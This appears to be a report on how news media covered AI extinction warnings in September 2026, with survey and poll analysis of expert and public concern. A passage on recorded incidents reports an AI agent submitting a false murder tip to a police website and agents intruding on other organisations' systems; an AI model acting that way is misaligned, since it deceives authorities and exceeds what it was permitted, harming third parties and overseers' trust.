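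PBS's Geoff Bennett asked about the industry's motives and had Ramkumar explain the chain of events behind the 10% figure. Ramkumar said the worst case depended on highly uncertain steps. Fortune (2026) published criticism from the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting" because he gave no specific examples of negligence that anyone could correct.

Conservative critics object to the same coverage for different reasons. Graham compares it with warnings about global warming and says broadcasters deal in "forecasts, not facts". Graham, Ball and Bode agree only that the networks were too credulous. Ball and Bode want coverage to be more suspicious of technology companies, while Graham wants less talk of disaster and less hostility to Trump.

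### The charge that extinction crowded out present harms

Many people in September shared Lennard's objection in The Intercept that talk of doomsday lets executives sidestep harm already under way. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, listed what he thought was missing from the coverage: insurers that use AI to deny health care, damage to workers, the industry's abandoned climate goals and regulators who no longer function. He adds that words such as "corruption" would have led reporters to stories that their outlets' owners dislike, and notes that Coxon told Fox News he agreed with Trump that doomsday scenarios about global warming were overplayed.

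The coverage did include some present dangers. ABC's *This Week* reported the attacks on Hugging Face and RubyGems, along with Anthropic's account of scientists who had allegedly tried to use its models to develop biological weapons. But these dangers make loss of control or mass death easier to imagine. The harms Lennard and Bode have in mind, such as a denied insurance claim, don't have that effect.

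Nobody has established whether stories about AI's role in wrongful arrests, discrimination and health insurance became rarer. ABC News still reported a Tennessee grandmother's lawsuit over facial recognition that September, so extinction didn't displace such stories completely. A fair test would compare the number of these stories in the weeks before and after 8 September. Even a drop would leave open whether the public cared less about these harms, a question researchers have studied in experiments.

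### The charge that readers couldn't judge

Linehan (2026) complained in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers". The complaint is fair, since viewers that week heard a researcher say that everyone might die and a president say that it was a hoax. A viewer who knows nothing else can only choose whom to trust, and in the United States that choice tends to follow party loyalty.

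No one knows the true probability, so journalists couldn't have reported it. But they could have explained that Hubinger's figure was a personal judgement, as Stanciuc did, and what evidence would raise or lower it. Amodei began to explain this on *This Week*, where he said a single 10% figure makes the outcome sound like a roll of the dice. He thinks the danger is very low if people take the right paths and higher than 10% if they take the wrong ones. The harder question is how anyone could tell which paths are right.

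Jennifer O'Connell made a more practical complaint in December, writing that the people who issue the warnings never seem able to name projects or companies that a government could shut down, or individuals it could punish. Lorenz had said something similar about Coxon. Their point applies less to Amodei and Altman, who at least committed themselves to outside evaluators, but it helps explain why the warnings might alarm a reader who still doesn't know what to ask for.

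### Who could put extinction on the agenda

A Nobel laureate had warned of catastrophe since 2023, and more than 1,100 employees signed the July letter, but neither led to a week of news like the one that followed Coxon's post. Outsiders had even less success. Ball mentions *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who make essentially the same argument from a research institute outside the companies.

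Unlike outside critics, Coxon had recently worked inside the laboratories, had made a visible sacrifice, and had colleagues willing to confirm his account. Insiders also controlled much of the information that made his warning credible, including what they knew about the agents' attacks. News coverage therefore still depended on the companies, as it does when they launch a product, but this time it drew on employees before executives.

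Once the story was running, coverage gave more weight to powerful people and companies. PBS opened with Coxon on the Wednesday, but in the part of ABC's newscast that Graham quotes, the president came first, followed by the rival companies' agreement and then an unnamed "former AI researcher".

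## Is AI risk under-reported or exaggerated?

Whether AI risk is under-reported or exaggerated depends on what the coverage is compared with. Up to late 2024, the news media gave extinction about as much attention as AI researchers did when listing their worries, but little relative to public concern or the size of the possible loss. Counts of recorded incidents can't settle the question, because most of those records come from news reports.

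### Expert concern

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers in the summer of 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 answers by hand into about 50 categories. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth, appearing in 3.4% of the answers. In a post for Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam calls the result a corrective to media hype about existential risk.

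Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in about 7% of the articles that reported harm, roughly twice the share of researchers who named it. This suggests the press had not neglected extinction, though the comparison is loose because an article can mention several dangers and the survey asked for only one. Only 2.7% of researchers at most named environmental damage or the use of energy and water, so the near absence of the environment from the news, which puzzled Allaham and colleagues, is less surprising than it seems.

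The ranking depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. Separate categories cover alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, they make up at most 12%, a small minority but more than any single category.

Surveys that ask for probabilities sound much more alarming. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. For one version of the question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that, across four versions, 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

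These results are compatible because 3% is the share of researchers who named extinction as their greatest worry, while 5% is the median probability researchers gave it. If 100 researchers each see a 5% chance of extinction but worry most about disinformation, which they consider certain, none of them names extinction, yet the median probability is 5%. If three researchers instead expect AI to kill everyone and the other 97 see no chance of it, 3% name extinction and the median is zero. An open question about the greatest worry doesn't show whether researchers dismiss a danger or take it seriously but rank it second.

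A researcher who believed in a 5% chance of extinction and weighed dangers by both likelihood and damage would probably name extinction first. Most researchers don't, so either they weigh dangers differently or they don't hold the 5% estimate very firmly.

O'Donovan and colleagues distrust the probability questions. They say that asking them treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain those researchers are. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the group's survey, discusses an experiment in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they were shown examples of other rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". She says she knows of no other such result, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers than other researchers.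 She accepts that the forecasts are rough and often inconsistent, and notes that some respondents had outcomes other than literal extinction in mind.

Both surveys could also have attracted unusual people. About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted answered at least one question. In the London survey, 7.6% of those invited started, and the team analysed answers from about 4%. AI Impacts did not mention risk in its invitation, and respondents who had thought little about the subject had the same median of 5%. For comparison, the audience at the Harvard event, who chose to attend, had a median of about 50% before it began.

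Experts' concerns also vary with what they expect AI to become. In the London survey, 5% of those who thought AGI was inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. The paper suggests that this lack of knowledge affects how they judge the risk, but people who already worry also have more reason to read about AI safety.

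Researchers' views offer little support to critics who say that coverage of AI is too favourable. In the London survey, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and only 9% said the risks were greater. Many of them build AI or use it in their work, which may make them see it more favourably. Their views may also have changed since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. But researchers could favour this because they are more concerned about misuse or job losses than about extinction.

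### Public concern

Coverage of existential risk looks thin compared with public concern. The risk appeared in only about 3% of AI articles up to late 2024. In October 2025, eleven months before Coxon's resignation, 53% of American adults told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that a majority also saw such a risk in a poll published a week after the resignation.

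That sequence suggests that coverage trailed concern, but earlier news may have helped create the concern. The 2023 letters had already put extinction in the headlines. Films may have contributed too. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Ars Technica reporter Benj Edwards says everyone has grown up with science fiction about AI taking over. To find out which came first, researchers would have to ask the same question every month and compare the answers with a count of stories. If the news does shape concern, researchers can't use concern as an independent test of the news.

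Poll answers are also a poor guide to what people expect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, members of the public gave a 35% chance that AI will cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Human extinction would count as such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than that by the same date. The two surveys questioned different people, and YouGov's question, as SmarterArticles describes it, had no deadline. Even so, many people who call extinction "likely" are probably expressing unease rather than making a forecast.

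### Recorded incidents

The OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database both draw on media reports, so their counts of past harm are less objective than they seem. They can show whether deepfakes get more attention than wrongful arrests among reported cases, but not what the press has missed.

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October, along with other unintended actions by its models on real websites. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Until the company noticed what Claude had done, a reporter had almost no way to find out. Anyone who later compared the date of the incident with the date of the first article would see a gap of months and might wrongly blame newsrooms for it.

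*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) places Anthropic's disclosure among several recent incidents in which AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems.

A second list, compiled without the news, would help. Suppose that journalists have reported 200 incidents, that a regulator has received 50 complaints, and that 10 incidents appear on both lists. The press has then found one in five of the regulator's cases. If it finds other incidents at the same rate, there were about 1,000 in all:

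total ≈ (200 × 50) ÷ 10 = 1,000

These numbers are invented. The method works only if appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. Serious cases tend to attract both reporters and complaints, which would make the estimate too low. Neither list would include an incident that only the company knew about.

Even a complete record of past incidents would leave out dangers that have not yet occurred. If coverage were judged by that record, extinction from AI would deserve none. A reader who thinks the danger is imaginary may accept that, but the same standard would have excluded articles about nuclear war between superpowers, which has never happened.

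### Expected harm

Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do, so an unlikely event can justify a great deal of coverage if the damage would be large enough. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts about the disaster described above and about a far larger one, in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population (at least 800 million people) within five years. The experts estimated the chance of this larger catastrophe separately for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030.

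| Event by 2050 | Median expert's probability | Deaths at the threshold | Probability × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62% | 50 | 31 |
| More than 10% of people die, slow progress | 1% | 800 million | 8 million |
| More than 10% of people die, rapid progress | 5% | 800 million | 40 million |

The last column is crude, since either event could kill many more people than the threshold requires, and the first could do $100 billion in damage without killing anyone. But the difference between the two events is still enormous. An editor who went by likelihood would concentrate on the smaller disaster, while one who went by expected harm would write almost entirely about the catastrophe. The loss from extinction is larger still if one counts the future generations who would never live.

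Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the Freethink article, traces this reasoning to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it will do the most good. She objects that if the survival of humanity is at stake, almost any measure seems acceptable, including surveillance of computers and a ban on private commercial AI.

Editors also have reason to be cautious because the result depends on a probability that nobody can check. If the experts' 1% fell by a factor of a million, about as far as the answers did in the lightning experiment, the expected toll would fall from 8 million deaths to 8. The calculation also has no upper limit, so a person who predicts a larger catastrophe gets more coverage without offering better evidence. A newspaper that followed the rule strictly would therefore favour its most extreme sources.

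Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* share Lennard's worry that speculation about the future distracts society from present harms. Those harms have identifiable victims, and courts and regulators can often address them.

Grace defends rough forecasts by arguing that every decision to rush or regulate a technology already depends on a guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than unstated ones. But AI Impacts also recommends that people respond to the numbers with more analysis instead of acting on the exact figures. For a newsroom, that would mean paying a reporter to examine safety tests. Revealing a failed test could lead a company or government to act, while readers learn little from another article that repeats a 10% estimate. Expected harm is therefore a better reason to investigate AI companies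 than to lead every newscast with the risk of extinction.

### Neglect, panic or repetition

Safety advocates say the press neglects the most severe risks. Hashim has put this most plainly, in his comparison with climate change. Coxon gave a different reason the danger might be understated. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, a reporter can quote them accurately and still make them seem calmer than they are. His evidence is conversations that outsiders can't check, although several colleagues went public with their own fears that week.

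Weiss-Blatt argues the opposite, that the press exaggerates these risks. In Freethink she wrote that dystopian depictions of AI had "far outweighed the utopian ones". She cites Roe and Perkins' study of British headlines from early 2023, in which only 13% were about positive uses. The rest were not necessarily apocalyptic, however, since a headline can also report a lawsuit or explain how a chatbot works. The larger studies of whole articles found that only a small share of AI coverage mentioned extinction.

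She has better evidence on readership, which those studies don't measure. A Guardian writer said in 2023 that an article on AI's worst cases had drawn five times as many readers as one on its best cases. If the 3% of AI articles that mention extinction each drew five times as many readers as other AI articles, they would account for about 13% of the reading. One pair of articles can't establish that ratio, but the example shows how a reader could sincerely have an impression of constant doom even if few articles mention extinction.

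Weiss-Blatt also wants reporters to say who is issuing a warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds their work. She names the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn among the main funders of groups concerned with existential risk. This information helps readers judge a source's motives, but it can't show whether the warning is true. Reporters could usefully ask the same questions when they cover product launches.

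Nielsen thinks the main fault in AI coverage is that reporters repeat the industry's promises and threats. He acknowledges sensational stories about killer robots but thinks uncritical, industry-led coverage is more common. He cites Canadian researchers who found that newspapers covered AI mainly as business news and quoted very few critics. He also quotes Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, who accuses news organisations of hyping AI in each period of enthusiasm "without even looking into their archives" to see what they wrote decades ago.

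Nielsen's explanation covers more cases than the other two, because a newsroom that accepts a company's sales forecast may also accept its doomsday forecast. Hashim and Weiss-Blatt could each find supporting examples in the same newspaper. But most of Nielsen's evidence is older than generative AI, as he points out, and his explanation doesn't fit the three US dailies well, because Vicsek and colleagues found little hype in them. His criticism applies best to the articles in those dailies that quoted only people with a stake in the product.

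### Drama instead of hype

João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen reject "hype" as a description of news coverage of AI. They studied three newspapers, one American, one Dutch and one Brazilian, and found that all three presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain. They call this a "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle for power and journalists take part in the story they are telling. All three newspapers often compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change.

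Drama needs both danger and promise, which helps explain why the same outlets can seem both too frightened and too enthusiastic. But almost any lively coverage of a conflict could count as drama, so it is hard to say what evidence would disprove this idea. The claim about inevitability is easier to test, because a researcher can count how many articles mention the option of not building or not using a system.

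The study's main criticism of the press follows from that claim. Magalhães told the University of Manchester that journalists had served the interests of Big Tech by presenting AI as inevitable, and arguably should have given more space to people who call for "radical resistance". By September 2026, the heads of two leading companies were themselves discussing a slowdown, so the news was covering whether AI development could be restrained. But a plan to slow down still involves building the technology eventually, and people who call for radical resistance object to more than the pace of development.

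### Disputes about facts and disputes about purpose

Collecting the right data would settle some of these disagreements, but not those about what news is for.

| Question | Kind of dispute | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Has extinction become a regular subject since September 2026? | Factual | A count of articles and airtime |
| Do alarming articles attract more readers? | Factual | Readership figures from many publishers |
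| Do donors or licensing deals change coverage? | Factual | Similar newsrooms with and without the money |
| Does coverage lead public concern or follow it? | Factual | Repeated polls alongside story counts |
| Should a possible catastrophe take space from present harms? | Purpose of news | A judgement about whom the news should serve |
| Should opponents of AI get more space than their numbers suggest? | Purpose of news | A judgement about what public debate needs |

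Hashim and Lennard disagree about the purpose of news, so they could agree on every count in the first four rows and still want different stories on the front page.

The probability of extinction from AI is a question of fact, but researchers' estimates range from almost nothing to near certainty, and no experiment can soon show which is right. Editors have to choose how much coverage to give the risk before anyone knows the answer, and that choice depends on whether they would rather risk raising a false alarm or failing to warn of a real danger.

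## How worried is the public about AI?

Americans are more worried than hopeful about AI, though few count it among their most important political issues. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys from 2026 for the website Our World in Data. In all five, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. But the gap was 43 percentage points in one survey and 21 in another, largely because the pollsters asked different questions.

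### How pollsters find respondents

Roser included only probability samples, in which the pollster selects people at random, and excluded opt-in panels, which anyone can join. Quinnipiac University called randomly generated phone numbers, and the other four pollsters used online panels whose members were invited at random, mostly by post.

A pollster running an opt-in poll can weight the answers so that the sample matches the population in age, sex or education. Weighting doesn't help if the people who sign up differ from the population in some way the pollster hasn't measured, such as how carefully they read the questions. In one opt-in poll that Roser cites, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked its random panel the same question, 3% agreed.

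Careless answers distort small percentages most. If one respondent in ten picks yes or no at random, an opinion that nobody holds will appear to have 5% support, while one that half the population holds will still come out at 50%. An opt-in poll is therefore a better guide to whether most people want AI regulated than to how many feel certain that it will kill them.

Random panels have a weakness too, because most people who are invited don't take part. Pew writes to randomly chosen addresses and invites the adult in each household with the next birthday. In the *Methodology* (Park, 2026) for its October 2026 survey, Pew reports that 88% of the panel members it approached took part. The response rate drops to 3% when Pew also counts everyone who ignored the original invitation or later left the panel. If people who avoid surveys think differently about AI, Pew's results will be wrong by an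 unknown amount.

### Concern since 2021

Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the results for each year:

| | All adults, more excited | All adults, more concerned | Under 30, more concerned | Aged 50–64, more concerned |
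|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 15% | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 10% | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 11% | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 10% | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| June 2026 | 9% | 52% | 55% | 47% |

Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023. News coverage of AI surged then as ChatGPT spread, but millions of people also began using chatbots, so the timing doesn't show that the news caused the worry. The question's wording has also changed slightly since 2021, when Pew gave a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs".

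The overall share of adults who are mainly concerned about AI has hardly changed since 2023, but it rose from 42% to 55% among those under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

Other questions do show a recent rise. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Gallup (2026) found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, returning to about its 2023 level. Pew's question could miss such a rise because respondents choose which of two feelings is stronger. Someone who was already mainly concerned in 2025 and has since become far more concerned would give the same answer both times.

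Worry about jobs has grown in both Pew's and Quinnipiac's polls. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in eleven months.

### The effect of a middle answer

Much of the difference between the surveys comes from whether they offered a middle answer. The table also includes a February and March survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026). Roser used a later survey by the same center.

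| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | What people judged | Negative | In between | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 22–28 June | Feelings about AI's growing use in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | 4–11 May | Harm and good in general | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg | February–March | AI's expected impact | 42% | 32% | 17% |
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | Harm and good in day-to-day life | 55% | Not offered | 34% |

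Gallup and Quinnipiac asked fairly similar questions, but only Gallup offered a middle answer. Quinnipiac's negative share was 16 points higher than Gallup's, and its positive share was 25 points higher. This suggests that more of Gallup's middle group would choose "good" than "harm" if they had to pick. The comparison is rough, since Gallup asked about society and Quinnipiac about people's own lives.

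A newspaper could accurately report that worried Americans outnumber enthusiastic ones by more than five to one, using Pew's figures, or by well under two to one, using Quinnipiac's.

Asking about concern and excitement separately lets people report both. In March, 80% of Quinnipiac's respondents were very or somewhat concerned about AI, and 35% were very or somewhat excited. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of respondents were both.

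The phrase "no matter how you ask" in Roser's title is a slight overstatement. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* found that 42% of voters thought AI would be more helpful in the future, while 39% thought it would be more harmful. People may be more willing to call AI "helpful" than "good", because they can find a tool helpful and still think it bad for society.

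### Fear for human survival

In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" It found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, while 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Roser concludes that 73% of Americans believe there is such a risk. That is true only in a weak sense, because the question was about what AI "could potentially" do. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still be somewhat concerned about it.

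Two other polls asked how likely it is. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll by the magazine The Argument of 3,008 registered voters. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | September | It is "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity | 17% |
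| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Quinnipiac | September | Very concerned about a threat to human survival | 38% |
| Politico | September | At least a "moderate" chance that AI could destroy humanity | About 67% |
| Quinnipiac | September | Very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival | 73% |

Question wording and the choice of respondents probably explain more of the gap than timing does. The Argument's poll predates the September warnings, so some of the gap could reflect a real change in opinion. But YouGov found 53% on a similar question in October 2025, about twice The Argument's figure, and fear is unlikely to have halved in the seven months between those two polls.

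These answers measure how likely people think disaster is, not whether they feel the terror described in Landymore's headline. Someone who sees a moderate chance of disaster may rarely think about it, and 22% of Politico's respondents saw a very small chance or none.

People also tend to worry more about what other people will do with AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and a larger share worried about misuse. Voters in the Foundation for American Innovation's research were more worried about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control. Similarly, news coverage up to late 2024 mentioned misuse and economic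 harm far more often than extinction.

### Trust and regulation

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% had no trust in them and 29% had "not so much", while 24% had some or a lot. Yet only 26% of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. These views are compatible, because people can find executives' warnings about their own products easier to believe than their promises.

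Support for regulation is very broad. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. A larger share, 91%, thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. The first result is more informative because the question included a drawback. The guardrails question was easier to agree with because it didn't specify what the guardrails would forbid.

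The same caution applies to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters in which 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll that posed a harder choice. In it, 73% said safe and responsible development mattered more than keeping a lead over other countries, and 23% said the lead mattered more.

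People who expect AI to go well are less likely to want more regulation, but many still do. In the spring, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 83% of those who expected AI to have a very negative impact thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive impact.

Many Americans doubt that the government will handle AI well. In a May poll by CBS News, two thirds of respondents thought that US policy probably or certainly would not ensure that people use AI appropriately. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. The survey, conducted from 24 to 28 September, found that 31% approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23%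 chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

### Slowing down or stopping

The AP-NORC survey also found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same result from February, with 63% choosing "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were not sure.

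Whether a poll lets people say they are unsure affects these figures. On 9–11 May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, and its three answers added up to 100%. About three weeks later, YouGov asked a similar question with answers that left room for people who weren't sure. The share who thought AI was advancing too quickly fell from 77% to 71% among Democrats and from 69% to 59% among independents. The change in answers is a likelier explanation for these drops than a sudden loss of worry.

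Wording makes an even larger difference to support for stopping AI development. The YouGov and AP-NORC questions don't ask what should happen next, but several others do:

- In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until companies prove it safe.
- In Politico's September poll, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify an outright pause.
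- In Quinnipiac's September poll, which offered four choices, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

A respondent uneasy about the pace may support a pause if it is the only alternative to carrying on, but prefer a slowdown when the pollster offers one. The conditions also differ, since proving that a system is safe is much harder than evaluating it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% of respondents chose either stopping or slowing, so campaigners can fairly say that most Americans want AI companies to change course, but not that most want development to halt. CBS News' poll also found that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

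### Opinion before and after the September warnings

Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after extinction warnings led the news. In March, 55% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in September 53% did. The share expecting more good than harm stayed at 34%.

The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was about the same, the margin for the difference between them is

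√(3.3² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.7 points

The true change could therefore be anywhere from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. This makes a large increase unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. The test is also rough because the polls were six months apart. Worry could have fallen over the summer and recovered in September, and two polls wouldn't show it.

Other pollsters reported rising concern. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from 18 to 21 September. The Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on 20 September, found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since the series began in March. A three-point rise in a sample of 1,277 could be due to chance. If opinion didn't change, lack of awareness alone can't explain it, because 69% said they had followed the news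 about AI companies calling for a slowdown.

Both sets of results can be right because YouGov asked how serious AI's risks are, while Quinnipiac asked about harm and good in daily life. Someone who watched the news that month could decide that extinction is a serious risk and still expect AI to be useful at work next year. Someone who already expected more harm than good in March could become much more frightened without changing their answer to Quinnipiac.

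Timing and method may also contribute. YouGov uses an opt-in panel and interviewed people while the story was still prominent. Quinnipiac published its results on 30 September, when AI had become less prominent in the news, so a brief rise might already have faded. It reported no question about human survival in March, so there is no earlier figure to compare with its 73%.

A later survey does suggest a broader shift. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that in Pew's survey of 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October, more people than before were worried that AI was moving too fast. The shares expecting it to harm the environment and school education also rose sharply, particularly because of changes among young adults. Extinction warnings would not obviously make people more pessimistic about schools, so they explain at most part of the shift.

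### Worry and salience

AI ranks low in salience, which is how much an issue is on people's minds compared with others. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain reports that 25% of all voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but didn't name it as a top-two issue.

That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues, or roughly 7% of those who expected it. About 5% of all other voters put AI in their top two. Expecting AI to end humanity therefore made almost no difference to whether a voter treated it as a leading issue. Even with a generous allowance for rounding in these figures, the great majority of voters who expected extinction had other priorities.

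One explanation, apart from the loose way people use "likely", is that AI's dangers seem to affect other people. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Only 21% thought AI affected their daily lives a lot.

A top-two question may also understate AI's political importance, because a voter who lists the cost of living may be thinking of a data centre that could raise electricity bills. In March, Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their community by 65% to 24%, and 72% of the opponents gave electricity costs as a reason. Data centres became a prominent issue in major races before the November midterm elections, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune.

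The Argument took its poll three months before the September news. Agenda-setting research would predict that the public considered AI more important once it led the newscasts, and repeating the poll question would show whether that happened.

### Differences between the parties

Until recently, Republicans were slightly more worried about AI than Democrats. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* shows that this gap had closed by June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. A year later, the figures were 49% for Republicans and 56% for Democrats.

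Concern that AI could end humanity has grown only among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

Democrats and Republicans differ most in how strongly they worry about AI. In March, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned about AI, but 49% of Democrats were very concerned, compared with 28% of Republicans. In YouGov's September poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

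Some of this probably reflects who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats have become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, reversing the earlier pattern. Trump's dismissal of the September warnings may also have widened the gap over risk. But liberals and conservatives could have diverged for other reasons since 2023, and the poll figures don't separate these causes.

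Republicans and Democrats still agree on a good deal. AP-NORC found that similar shares of each wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. In Politico's poll, 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. They differed more over a pause, which 44% of Trump voters and 58% of Harris voters favoured. A Fox News (2026) poll in May found that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

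### Britain, Europe and Asia

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or excited about AI. A median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited, IT-Online reports. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Greece, Australia and Brazil were mainly concerned, compared with only 16% in South Korea and 19% in India, according to eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI's Global Impact*.

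"More excited than concerned" was not the most common answer in any of the 25 countries, including South Korea and India, where concern is low, so many people who aren't mainly worried have mixed feelings or no opinion.

Pew repeated its international research in 2026. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) covers 37 countries and describes concern as especially widespread in high-income ones. Concern about AI and awareness of it had both grown in some places. Pew published the results nine days after Coxon's resignation, so they almost certainly don't reflect the September warnings. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published on 18 September after a week of such warnings, does reflect them and reports rising worry in Britain.

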